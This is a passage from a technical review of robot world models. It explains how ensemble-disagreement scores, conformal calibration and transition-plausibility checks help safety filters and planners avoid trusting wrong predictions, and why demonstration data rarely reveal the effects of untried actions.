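where $u$ is an uncertainty score for the state and action that led to $z$, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and a score of 0.9 for the jump, the third value in the example becomes −0.6, and so does $V$. The safe-looking states after the jump can't raise it again, because $V$ keeps the minimum. A penalty subtracted from reward, as in MOPO, has no such memory.

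The score comes from five or ten small networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution $P_k$ over the next latent state from the current one and the action. UNISafe measures how far these $K$ distributions differ with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u = H\left(\frac1K\sum_k P_k\right) - \frac1K\sum_k H(P_k), \qquad H(P) = -\log\int p(x)^2\,dx.$$

$H$ is a form of entropy, so it is larger for more spread-out distributions. The first term is the entropy of the pooled predictions, which grows both when the system is noisy and when the networks disagree. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which reflects only the noise. Subtracting it leaves the part due to disagreement.

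If two networks predict one variable with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the formula simplifies to $u = \log\left[2/(1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2})\right]$.

| Gap between the means | Standard deviation of each prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The score is zero whenever the networks agree, however noisy the system is. A gap of 0.2 between their predicted means is much weaker evidence of extrapolation when outcomes are noisy, because networks fitted to noisy recordings predict somewhat different means even where data are fairly plentiful.

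This correction is only as reliable as the predicted variances, which Chua and colleagues warned are arbitrary away from the data. If the networks predict large variances for an unfamiliar action, the score may be low even when their means differ widely. The score also can't exceed $\log K$, which is about 1.6 for five networks and 2.3 for ten. Once the predictions barely overlap, moving them farther apart hardly changes the score, so it works better with a threshold than as an estimate of the error's size.

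Seo and colleagues first train the world model, freeze it, and then fit the small networks to its latent states. They report weaker representations and less reliable uncertainty when several predictors are trained inside the world model, which means fitting them to a latent space that is still changing. Using several copies of a large world model would also take a lot of compute. But with separate networks, $u$ measures disagreement among those networks, which can all agree on a transition that the world model gets wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the separate ensemble may not capture the model's true uncertainty.

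### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A threshold that is too low makes the filter interrupt ordinary driving, and one that is too high lets the jumps through. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, which uses recordings kept out of training. Suppose there are nine such trajectories and each has one score:

0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.58.

To accept a new trajectory from the same source at least 80% of the time, we can set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is 0.8 times one more than the number of trajectories, rounded up. Here $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.31. If the new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, and in eight of them it is at most 0.31. The scores don't need to follow any particular distribution.

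Seo and colleagues summarize the scores of all the transitions in a trajectory with a single high quantile. In the car experiments, they ignore the highest 5% of a trajectory's scores and take the largest of the rest. They had found that the maximum gave thresholds too loose to detect unfamiliar transitions, because the scores are noisy. For example, if 99 transitions score about 0.2 and one spikes to 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 but the quantile is about 0.2.

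The car experiment used 500 calibration trajectories. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, at least 95% of the transitions in a new familiar trajectory fall below the threshold. The experiment on a real robot arm had only 30 calibration trajectories and used 90% for both figures, so a familiar trajectory of 300 steps can raise 30 false alarms and still satisfy the guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 calibration trajectories, the true share of familiar trajectories that meet the condition has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across sets, and about a 4% chance of being below 80%.

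The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. It would hold even if the score were a random number, in which case the filter would accept familiar and unfamiliar transitions equally often. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, that calibration alone does not guarantee detection or safety. They also found cases in which ensemble disagreement fell as an action moved farther from the demonstrated ones, because all the ensemble members had learned to respond too weakly to the action.

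Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Seo and colleagues argue that a transition above the threshold can reliably be classed as out-of-distribution, since familiar transitions rarely score so high. But if 1% of transitions are unfamiliar, and the filter flags all of them along with 5% of the familiar ones, only about one alarm in six is for an unfamiliar transition.

### Results on the simulated car

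In the first test, the car fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres from the centre line, which none of the 1,000 training trajectories do. Seo and colleagues knew the true dynamics, so they could compute which states were safe and check whether $V$ had the right sign in the safety monitor built from each score. The figures therefore don't directly measure how well a score identifies individual unfamiliar transitions.

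The paper counts safe states as positives. Raising the threshold by 0.3 makes the filter more lenient, so the true positive rate rises from 0.93 to 0.98 and the true negative rate falls from 0.95 to 0.43. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. The last column comes from driving the car with each filter's policy from random starting states.

| What sets the uncertainty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Balanced accuracy | Drives without failure |
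|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted state | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Density of the state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence (UNISafe) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A check based on the density of the predicted state accepted 44% of the unsafe states, as one would expect if the world model often replaces a dangerous outcome with a familiar one. Scoring the state and action together, with the same kind of density model, reduced this to 13%. The paper's appendix describes the opposite mistake, safe states classified as unfamiliar, but that doesn't match its figures.

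The choice among the better transition scores mattered much less for balanced accuracy. Total uncertainty, here the variance among networks that predict only a mean, came within 0.01 of the Jensen–Rényi divergence. This car's motion has little randomness to separate out, so the test is unlikely to reveal any advantage of the more elaborate score.

Methods with similar balanced accuracy can also differ in how often they prevent failures. Density on state-action pairs scored 0.92 and total uncertainty scored 0.93, but 77% of drives were free of failure with density, compared with 94% with total uncertainty. A larger share of the density score's errors came from accepting unsafe states, and one such error can end a drive.

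In this test, the missing region and the dangerous region are identical, which favors a filter that treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous. In a second test, the training data included some of the dangerous region. The car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data contained 1,000 careful trajectories plus a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The plain filter uses the same method without an uncertainty score. The table gives balanced accuracy.

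| Random trajectories added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The uncertainty score helped most when the data contained few failures, and it made no difference with 500 random trajectories. Even with 50, the two filters' policies were about equally safe over all starting states (98% for the plain filter and 97% for UNISafe). UNISafe did better in 181 difficult starts with the car pointing at the obstacle, where it avoided failure 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the plain filter.

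For this test, Seo and colleagues also had to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped square. A car that avoids the obstacle may leave the square, which is harmless but unfamiliar, and the filter would otherwise forbid it. They tracked the car's true position to know when to switch the penalty off. A robot that works only from camera images would not have that information, so its filter would treat harmless and dangerous gaps in the data alike.

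### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

In the next, more practical task, a simulated robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stays on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 successful and failed trajectories, and each filter then supervised the same control policy on 1,000 random starts. An attempt counts as unfinished if time runs out before it succeeds or fails.

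| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Plain | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

In 1,000 attempts, UNISafe had about 100 fewer failures than the plain filter, about 40 more successes and about 70 more unfinished attempts (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). It also overrode the controller about five times as often. The total-uncertainty filter had the lowest failure rate, partly because it kept the arm from finishing some attempts. UNISafe had the highest success rate, but the total-uncertainty filter may be better if dropping a block has serious consequences.

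How many tasks go unfinished with the filter depends on the controller. For a policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations, the failure rate was 0.44 with no filter, 0.51 with the plain filter and 0.15 with UNISafe, but UNISafe left 28% of attempts unfinished. The plain filter can increase failures if its fallback actions rely on escapes that exist only in the model.

Seo and colleagues also tried using the same uncertainty score as a penalty on the reward, as MOPO does with such scores. A policy trained this way on the recorded data failed in 63% of attempts. When UNISafe supervised that policy, failures fell to 26%, and 33% of attempts were unfinished. This suggests that a firm limit prevents accidents better than a penalty, although the experiment used only one penalty weight, and the penalised policy also had to learn the task from the recordings.

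Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on Jenga, where the tower collapses if the arm handles a block badly. The training data contained 480 successful trajectories, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had ended in collapse, this time with a filter able to intervene. Because the plain filter overestimated safety, they set it to intervene at a higher safety value. Even so, the tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe.

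That is a large difference, but every replayed sequence was a known failure, so the test can't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move. The recorded commands also don't adapt after an intervention, so they may miss the tower once a filter has moved the arm. A replay still counts as safe if the arm no longer does anything useful.

A few demonstrations with altered scenes show how the uncertainty score differs from a measure of visual novelty. The score stayed below the threshold when the target block had a new colour, and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, even the fallback action scored above the threshold, so the system stopped the arm under an extra rule for cases where the filter can find no familiar action.

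### Calibrating the error as well as the score

Seo and colleagues state that the model can still incorrectly predict a transition classified as in-distribution, especially in complex or random systems. The calibration cannot fix this because it sets a threshold on disagreement without comparing predictions with true outcomes. But the held-out recordings contain the true next image, so the same procedure can calibrate the model's error.

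*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) measures the divergence between the predicted distribution of the next latent state and the encoding of the image that actually came next, at each step of a held-out trajectory. Each trajectory's score is its largest divergence. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate a limit on these scores so that, with a chosen probability, no step of a new trajectory from the same source exceeds it. Seo and colleagues had found the maximum too loose for ensemble disagreement. It gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every step, but a single spike can determine a trajectory's score.

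Their filter uses the limit to prepare for bad predictions rather than to detect them. It searches for the most harmful next state within the limit and chooses an action that is safe even in that case. For a robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula, that might mean planning for an egg that sticks or flips.

The search needs a second calibrated threshold, on how unfamiliar the imagined state may be. Seo and Bajcsy tested the importance of this threshold on a car whose steering sometimes reverses. With both thresholds, the filter classified 3.7% of the safe states as unsafe. Without the familiarity threshold, it classified 38.1% of them as unsafe, because the search found disasters that could not happen. Checking the predicted state alone is useful here because an unrestricted search for harm produces many states that look wrong, which the check can exclude. The same check failed on the jumping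 car because the predicted state looked right.

Halving the error limit raised the share of unsafe states that the filter missed from 4.6% to 13.6%, and doubling it raised the false alarm rate from 3.7% to 12.6%. In a simulated task where an arm tips one block onto another, with varying weight and friction, the failure rate was 54% without a filter, 54% with the plain filter, and 19% with the calibrated search.

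Calibrating the error makes the guarantee more relevant, but the guarantee still applies only to trajectories like those used for calibration. In the example with nine scores, the new trajectory was equally likely to take any place in the order because nobody had selected it. That is no longer true when a planner compares hundreds of trajectories and picks one for its low predicted cost, because the planner may be selecting for model error. Seo and Bajcsy warn that their own search can weaken the guarantee by steering imagined rollouts away from the calibration data.

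Two other methods calibrate measured errors in latent states. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also treats the error and the region of familiar states as separate quantities. To cover a plan of $T$ steps, it divides the permitted probability of failure by $T$. For example, a permitted probability of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each step, and the limit on the error is then infinite with fewer than 399 calibration scores. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the limit for changing conditions as the robot measures new errors. It uses trajectory-level calibration to keep the limit from becoming so wide that the filter guards against physically meaningless states.

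### Checking whether one state can follow another

The simulated car's jump would be easy to recognise by comparing the states before and after it, since no car can cross the map in a twentieth of a second. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on this idea. The detector estimates whether the predicted next state could follow the current state under any action.

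Alrasheed and colleagues train MEND's network much like the one in Score-Guided Planning, but they train it on the next states of real transitions and add the current state as an input. When applied to a predicted next state, the network indicates how that state would have to change to plausibly follow the current one. The detection score is the squared length of this correction.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on released DINO-WM models for two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. They took predictions from held-out recordings and counted those with an error above the median as wrong. MEND's area under the curve was 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single Gaussian fitted to valid states. They acknowledge that the Gaussian is a weak baseline, and they didn't compare MEND with an ensemble. Because half of all predictions counted as wrong, the test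 also differs from a search for rare large errors, although they report that the result was stable when they moved the cut-off.

The paper describes the method as label-free, which is true of training, because the network is never given a world model's prediction or its error. But Alrasheed and colleagues standardise the score using its mean and spread on predictions known to be correct. This doesn't affect the area under the curve, because it shifts and rescales every score in the same way. Anyone using the standardised score to choose an alarm threshold would still need a set of verified predictions.

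Because DINO-WM represents an image as 196 patches, the correction also shows where a prediction is wrong. The most suspicious fifth of the patches contained about a third of the error after one step and over 80% of it deep into a rollout. Moving the prediction a short way in the suggested direction reduced the error in nearly every case, but only by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the correction can only move a prediction towards the set of plausible successors. MEND therefore can't correct or detect an error when the predicted state is a plausible successor but not the true one.

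Such errors include any outcome that a different action would have produced. If a model predicts half the speed that a push really gives the cart, the predicted state is one that a gentler push would reach, and MEND would accept it. In principle, a second check could catch this. The probability of a next state splits into two factors:

$$p(\hat z' \mid z, a) \propto p(\hat z' \mid z)\; p(a \mid z, \hat z').$$

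MEND estimates the first factor. The second is how well the action explains the step from $z$ to $\hat z'$. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this second factor as a detector by training a network to infer the action from the two states and comparing the inferred action with the one taken. On Wall, the detector scored 0.49, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the world model receiving the action as input, so that even its wrong predictions usually remain consistent with that action. Giving the action to MEND's own network didn't help either (0.799 with it and 0.801 without).

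On the simulated car, by contrast, adding the action to the density model raised balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.92. But that model otherwise used only the predicted state, while MEND already compares two states. Alrasheed and colleagues also took their actions from recorded trajectories, while the safety filter had to assess actions that would take the car outside its data. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the action would still be uninformative if a planner had chosen it.

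## Unfamiliar actions in familiar states

Scoring the whole transition catches some errors that checking only the predicted state misses, such as the simulated car's jump. But a model can learn an action's effect only from data in which the action varies. Demonstrations often contain little of this variation, because an expert tends to make only the one sensible push from each position. The planner has to compare that push with others that nobody tried from there.

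### When the data can't separate action from state

Suppose each newton of push raises a cart's speed by 0.1 m/s, so the next speed is $v' = v + 0.1F$. The recordings come from a controller that aims for 1.5 m/s by pushing with $F = 2(1.5 - v)$. Substituting this push gives $v' = 0.8v + 0.3$, a rule that ignores the push but still fits every recording exactly. At 0.5 m/s, the controller pushes with 2 newtons and the cart reaches 0.7 m/s. Pushes of 0 and 3 newtons would lead to 0.5 and 0.8 m/s, but a model that had learned the second rule would predict 0.7 m/s for both.

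The recordings include every speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s and every push from 0 to 3 newtons, so checking the state and the action separately doesn't reveal that their combination is new. More recordings from the same controller wouldn't help, because both rules would fit them too.

*AnyGoal* (2026) describes the general case. If a policy $\pi$ collected the data, the next states that follow a state $s$ in the recordings have the distribution

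$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da,$$

where $T$ is the true response of the system. Where $\pi$ takes nearly the same action every time, a model can fit the recordings by learning $T^\pi$, which doesn't depend on the action at all.

The density of a state-action pair is the product $p(s)\,p(a \mid s)$. It can be low because the state is rare or because the action is rare in that state. A planner compares plans that start from the same state, so at the first step $p(s)$ is the same for all of them and any difference in coverage comes from $p(a \mid s)$.

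*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) tested how this affects planning. When the actions taken at each state varied little, the chosen action sequence could end far from where the model predicted. As the actions varied more, the set of endpoints that the model predicted to be reachable came closer to the true set.

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "counterfactual collapse" for a model whose predictions look plausible but don't distinguish actions with different consequences. Zhou and Zhang's measure of how well a model distinguishes such actions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with planning success, although they compared only five kinds of model. Computing this measure requires the outcomes of alternative actions, which demonstrations don't contain.

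Trained models seem rarely to ignore the action completely. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues replaced or shuffled the actions given to 20 trained models, and the one-step error rose by at least 20% in every case. All the models were using the action, but several predicted its effect badly.

### Branches from demonstrated states

In *pico-WAM*, Keivalya Pandya directly tested what a model gains from seeing actions other than the demonstrated ones. He started with 206 demonstrations of Push-T, containing 25,444 transitions. At every fourth recorded state, he added random noise to the next eight demonstrated actions and executed the noisy actions in a simulator. This produced 6,013 branches with 48,104 transitions.

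He then trained one model on the demonstrations and another on an equal mix of demonstrations and branches. Both started from the same parameters and received the same number of updates, and he repeated the comparison over 15 training runs. The models received the true physical state as well as an image, so their errors are unlikely to come from poor vision.

The table gives squared errors, scaled by the spread of each variable in the training data. The errors for recorded actions are for all state variables after 15 steps, while those for random actions are for the block alone after 10 steps.

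| Test | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, held-out demonstrations | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Recorded actions, new episodes | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| Random actions, held-out demonstrations | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Random actions, new episodes | 0.041 | 0.015 |

The two models were equally accurate on held-out demonstrations, the usual test of a world model. Under random actions from the same recordings, training on the branches cut the squared error to less than a third, and the typical error in the block's position and angle fell from 14.8 to 7.1 pixels. The model trained only on demonstrations did slightly worse than a reference prediction that assumed the agent did nothing, which had an error of 0.023.

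The new episodes came from a scripted expert with noise added to its actions. On these episodes, the branches halved the error even under the recorded actions, presumably because the noise made those actions less like the ones in the original demonstrations. The branches also visit states that the demonstrations never reached, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new actions in familiar states.

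Pandya next had both models rank the same 256 candidate plans at each of 1,911 states. The rank correlation between predicted and true cost rose from 0.49 to 0.80 with branches. The chosen plan's true cost exceeded the lowest available by 7.56 without branches and by 2.77 with them, where one unit is roughly one pixel.

### Better ranking and its effect on control

The effect on control depended on where the search began. The next table shows the largest overlap between block and target during an episode, averaged over runs.

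| Controller | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Search around the policy's proposal | 43.8% | 78.4% |
| Search around the previous plan | 21.3% | 51.1% |
| Policy without search | 72.1% | 71.4% |

Planning with the demonstration-trained model did much worse than following that model's own policy, which imitates the expert. Branches removed this deficit. A separate network trained only to imitate still reached 78.3%, about the same as the best planner. That planner completed the task more often (32.8% of episodes against 23.3%), but the advantage disappeared once Pandya tuned the imitation network.

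With branches, the planner still greatly overestimated the progress its chosen plans would make, predicting 10.9 pixels and achieving 1.2. Unfamiliar individual actions are probably not the main reason, since the search varied the policy's proposals by only a third as much as the branches had varied the expert's actions. But each plan lasted 12 steps, while a branch lasted eight, and picking the best-scoring of 256 candidates favours plans that the model overrates.

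To measure how much these errors hurt planning, Pandya scored the same kinds of proposals with the simulator instead of the model, and the overlap rose by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator only to generate proposals brought no detectable gain. When he used exact dynamics for everything, search around the previous plan still reached only 49.4%, which means no training data for the model could fix all of that planner's problems.

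A smaller study on opening a door gave a similar result. Mixing noisy expert episodes into the training data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, while imitation succeeded 98.6% of the time.

### Errors that change the ranking of actions

Ordinary prediction error mixes mistakes about how actions compare with mistakes that all the actions share. Min and colleagues separate the two. For $K$ candidates from the same state, let $z_j$ be the true latent outcome of candidate $j$ and $p_j$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$ over the candidates. Then

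$$\frac1K\sum_j \|p_j - z_j\|^2 = \|\bar p - \bar z\|^2 + \frac1K\sum_j \big\|(p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\big\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the shared error, and the second is the response error, which measures how badly the model predicts the differences between actions.

Suppose three pushes would move a block to positions 2, 4 and 6. Model A predicts 5, 7 and 9. Each prediction is 3 too high, so its shared error is 3² = 9 and its response error is zero. Model B ignores the action and predicts 4 every time, which gives no shared error and a response error of 2.7. Model B has the lower total error, but it can't rank the pushes. If the goal is at 10, model A correctly picks the third push.

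Shared error can still lead to a worse choice, though. If the goal is at 7, model A picks the second push because it predicts that push will land exactly on the goal, but the third push would actually land closer. An equal shift in every predicted position can change the ranking of the candidates, even though an equal shift in every score can't. In more than one dimension, only the part of the shift that lies along the differences between the candidates' predicted positions can change the ranking.

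Min and colleagues measured shared error and response error for four families of world model on four tasks, using 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states. Shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then used the true outcomes to correct one error or the other, and compared how well the corrected predictions ranked the plans by their real physical results. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the response error gave both a better ranking and better top candidates, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better in any of the 16.

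The result depends on which candidate plans are compared. These 300 came from the last iteration of a CEM search, when plans are very similar and so tend to share most of their error. With four plans per state that varied more, the response error made up 49% to 76% of the total. A separate study on LeWorldModel executed the average of the plans selected with each correction. In that study, correcting the shared error worked better on Push-T and on Reacher, a task with a two-link arm.

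Training on squared error can also teach a model to respond too weakly. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true responses, and $g$ the size of the predicted response relative to the true one. The response error, as a fraction of the true response's squared size, is

$$Q = (1 - c^2) + (g - c)^2.$$

If $c$ is 0.5, a response of the correct size has $Q = 1$, which is no better than predicting no response at all. Halving the response lowers $Q$ to 0.75 without improving the response's direction. On Push-T, extra training with squared error reduced $g$ from 0.71 to 0.25 over a 20-step rollout, with no detectable improvement in direction. A drop in response error can therefore mean that the model has become less sensitive to the action.

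Min and colleagues also tried several training objectives aimed at the responses. Some lowered the response error, but none was confirmed to improve planning success more than ordinary training of the same length.

### Reweighting rare actions

If a dataset contains a few examples of the neglected actions, training can give them more weight. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) includes this reweighting in CURE, a procedure for deciding whether to trust a video world model and what to do if not. Given a scene, the planner generates a video for each of a fixed set of actions and ranks the actions by predicted outcome.

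Suppose there are ten actions and 2,000 recorded clips. The default action accounts for 95.5% of the clips and each of the others for 0.5%, or ten clips. To train as if every action were equally common, each clip gets the weight

$$\frac{\text{desired share}}{\text{recorded share}},$$

which is 0.1/0.955 = 0.105 for the default and 0.1/0.005 = 20 for the rest. One rare clip then counts as much as 190 default clips. In CURE, the shares depend on the scene, a regression estimates the weights directly, and a cap limits them. The loss comes from *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026). A further stage, retargeting, replaces the equal shares with the planner's own probabilities, so that the model is most accurate for the actions the planner tends to choose.

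Cheung and He rebalanced Push-T by block position, which did not target unfamiliar actions because it changed how often each location appeared in training but not which actions appeared there.

The experiments covered a kicked ball, a simulated robot arm and tabletop pushing. Kim and colleagues controlled how often the recorded behaviour departed from its default action. They scored each decision by its regret, the loss compared with the best available action, scaled so that a random action averages 1. On simulated tabletop pushing, when 5% of clips departed from the default, reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 and retargeting lowered it further to 0.14. At 0.5%, all versions scored 0.72 to 0.73. Reweighting counts the few departing clips more heavily but adds no new evidence.

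Reweighting can also do harm. When the data already contained many alternative actions, large weights sometimes added more error through noise than they removed by reducing bias, and reweighting increased regret on a contact task for the robot arm. CURE therefore keeps the ordinary model when that model does better on CURE's checks.

### A test for individual decisions

To decide whether a model is good enough, Kim and colleagues compare the planner $\pi$ with the alternative of always taking some action $b$:

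$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = A_b - \varepsilon D_b, \qquad D_b = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(w_b - w_\pi)^2\big]}.$$

$A_b$ is the planner's average predicted advantage over always taking $b$, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error in predicting the value of an outcome, estimated on held-out clips. Each weight $w$ is the probability of an action under the planner, or under the rule "always take $b$", divided by its probability in the recordings. The average in $D_b$ is over the recorded clips. The planner passes if no $\mathrm{Cert}_b$ falls below zero by more than a set tolerance.

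With only two actions, $D_b$ equals $\sqrt{1/(1-q) + 1/q}$ if the planner always takes the default and a share $q$ of clips in the data contain the alternative. This is 2.3 when $q$ is 25%, 4.6 at 5% and 14.2 at 0.5%. With an error of 0.05, the predicted advantage has to exceed 0.12, 0.23 and 0.71, respectively, for the bound to favour the default, so whether a prediction is large enough depends on the dataset.

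The error $\varepsilon$ leaves out any mistake that is equal for all actions. Such a mistake cancels when actions are compared, because $\varepsilon$ measures errors in value rather than in latent position.

On simulated tabletop pushing, 22% of decisions passed a version of this test for single scenes, with an average regret of 0.06 compared with 0.38 for the others. Selecting the same share by video quality gave decisions with a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The test succeeds partly by distinguishing well-trained models from poor ones. Among decisions by a single model, the test's rank correlation with regret was −0.40, compared with about −0.03 for video quality. The single-scene test also skips actions whose weight exceeds the cap, so it gives little information on whether a rarely recorded action would have been better.

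### Choosing which actions to record

When no version of the model passes, CURE collects new clips. With $m$ possible actions and a weight cap of $M$, an action needs a share of at least $1/(mM)$ of the recordings in a scene for its weight to stay within the cap. If its estimated share is $p$ and there are $n$ recorded clips, the number of missing clips is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{n}{mM} - np\right\}.$$

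In the example with ten actions and 2,000 clips, a cap of 20 requires each action to have at least 0.5% of the clips, or ten. An action with four clips is six short, and one with none is ten short. CURE samples new actions in proportion to these shortfalls, executes them and retrains the model.

At the lowest level of support, 300 new clips chosen this way lowered regret on simulated tabletop pushing from 0.73 to about 0.30. Collecting 300 clips where the model was most uncertain gave 0.38, the same as recording more of the original behaviour, and following the planner's own choices gave 0.41. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions gave 0.31, so almost all of the benefit came from trying the neglected actions at all. The exact formula mattered more when the budget also had to cover datasets with better support. In that case, an even split needed 900 clips to match CURE's result with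 600.

The next table gives average regret over four task settings. The columns show the share of clips that depart from the default action.

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Reweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| New clips only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Penalty based on counts | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.152 |
| Penalty based on ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
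| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

CURE collected clips only in the 0.5% setting, and the two penalty methods received the same clips. CURE also averages more generated videos per action than they do, which accounts for part of its lead. With equal numbers of videos, it scored 0.385, 0.192 and 0.121, so its advantage over the ten-model penalty was small when support was high. One of the four settings uses recordings of a real robot, where nobody could execute the untried actions, so a separate model estimated their outcomes.

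### Data from more varied policies

A policy that varies its behaviour can also produce new actions. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations tends to lose variety late in training. Its average success may keep rising, but it becomes less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts from a difficult start. They call this chance of at least one success "coverage", and use it to measure the variety of useful behaviour rather than the spread of actions in each state.

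To see whether this affects world models, Sun and colleagues trained two of them for Push-T on a real robot. Both used the same demonstrations plus 200 attempts by a policy. One model's attempts came from early in the policy's training, when its behavior was more varied, and the other's came from the final stage. The test data came from stages in between. The model trained on the more varied attempts predicted the next four frames with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 decibels, compared with 26.8 for the other model, which corresponds to about 22% less squared pixel error. Its advantage was similar over the following four frames.

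In two simulated tasks, the more varied data also gave lower errors at every step, but the differences were small. Two steps ahead, the errors were 0.1033 versus 0.1059 on one task and 0.1275 versus 0.1291 on the other. Sun and colleagues report no error bars for these comparisons and didn't use the models for planning. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that better images don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

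### A bound for the planner's first candidates

One can restrict the planner to actions like those already in the data instead of adding more actions to the data. CEM draws its first candidates from the same Gaussian in every state, whereas recorded actions depend on the state. Random commands to a walking robot's eight joints make it twitch rather than take a step. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder to turn each run of four recorded actions into a short code called a skill. A decoder turns the skill back into actions, given the current state. The world model learns to predict the effect of skills, and the planner searches over skills.

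Training includes a term that pulls the skills towards the Gaussian from which the planner starts. Let $e(s,l)$ be the model's error for skill $l$ in state $s$, and suppose it never exceeds $B$. Let $q(l \mid s)$ be the distribution of skills in the training data at that state, and $\pi_0$ the planner's starting distribution. The average of a quantity between 0 and $B$ can differ between two distributions by at most $B$ times their total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Together, these facts give

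$$\mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi_0}[e(s,l)] \le \mathbb{E}_{l\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}[e(s,l)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0\big)}.$$

The model's average error on the planner's first candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for the mismatch between the planner's action distribution and the data's. Suppose the planner's Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, and the actions in the data have a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset but only 0.1 in a particular state. The divergence in that state is 1.8 and the penalty is $0.95B$, so the bound allows nearly the worst possible error. The pooled data doesn't show this mismatch because the two distributions agree when all states are combined.

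Experiments suggest that this mismatch contributes to the model's errors. LeWorldModel's errors on recorded actions were similar with and without skills. Its errors on the planner's first candidates were several times larger when planning over raw actions, and skills reduced them on most tasks. Averaged over three world models and four tasks, skills raised the success rate from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away. Skills trained without the term that aligns them with the planner gave no improvement, even when Couso Coddou and colleagues adjusted the planner to match the skills' overall mean and variance.

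More accurate predictions explain only part of the gain. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's success rate on the most distant goals rose from 6% to 33% with skills, even though skills did not reduce the prediction error on the planner's candidates beyond 40 steps. Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest that skills may also help by concentrating the search on behaviour found in the data.

That concentration becomes a problem when the data contain only one action per state. For the cart with the fixed controller, every skill could decode to the recorded push. The mismatch would then be zero and the predictions accurate, but the planner would have no alternative actions to compare.

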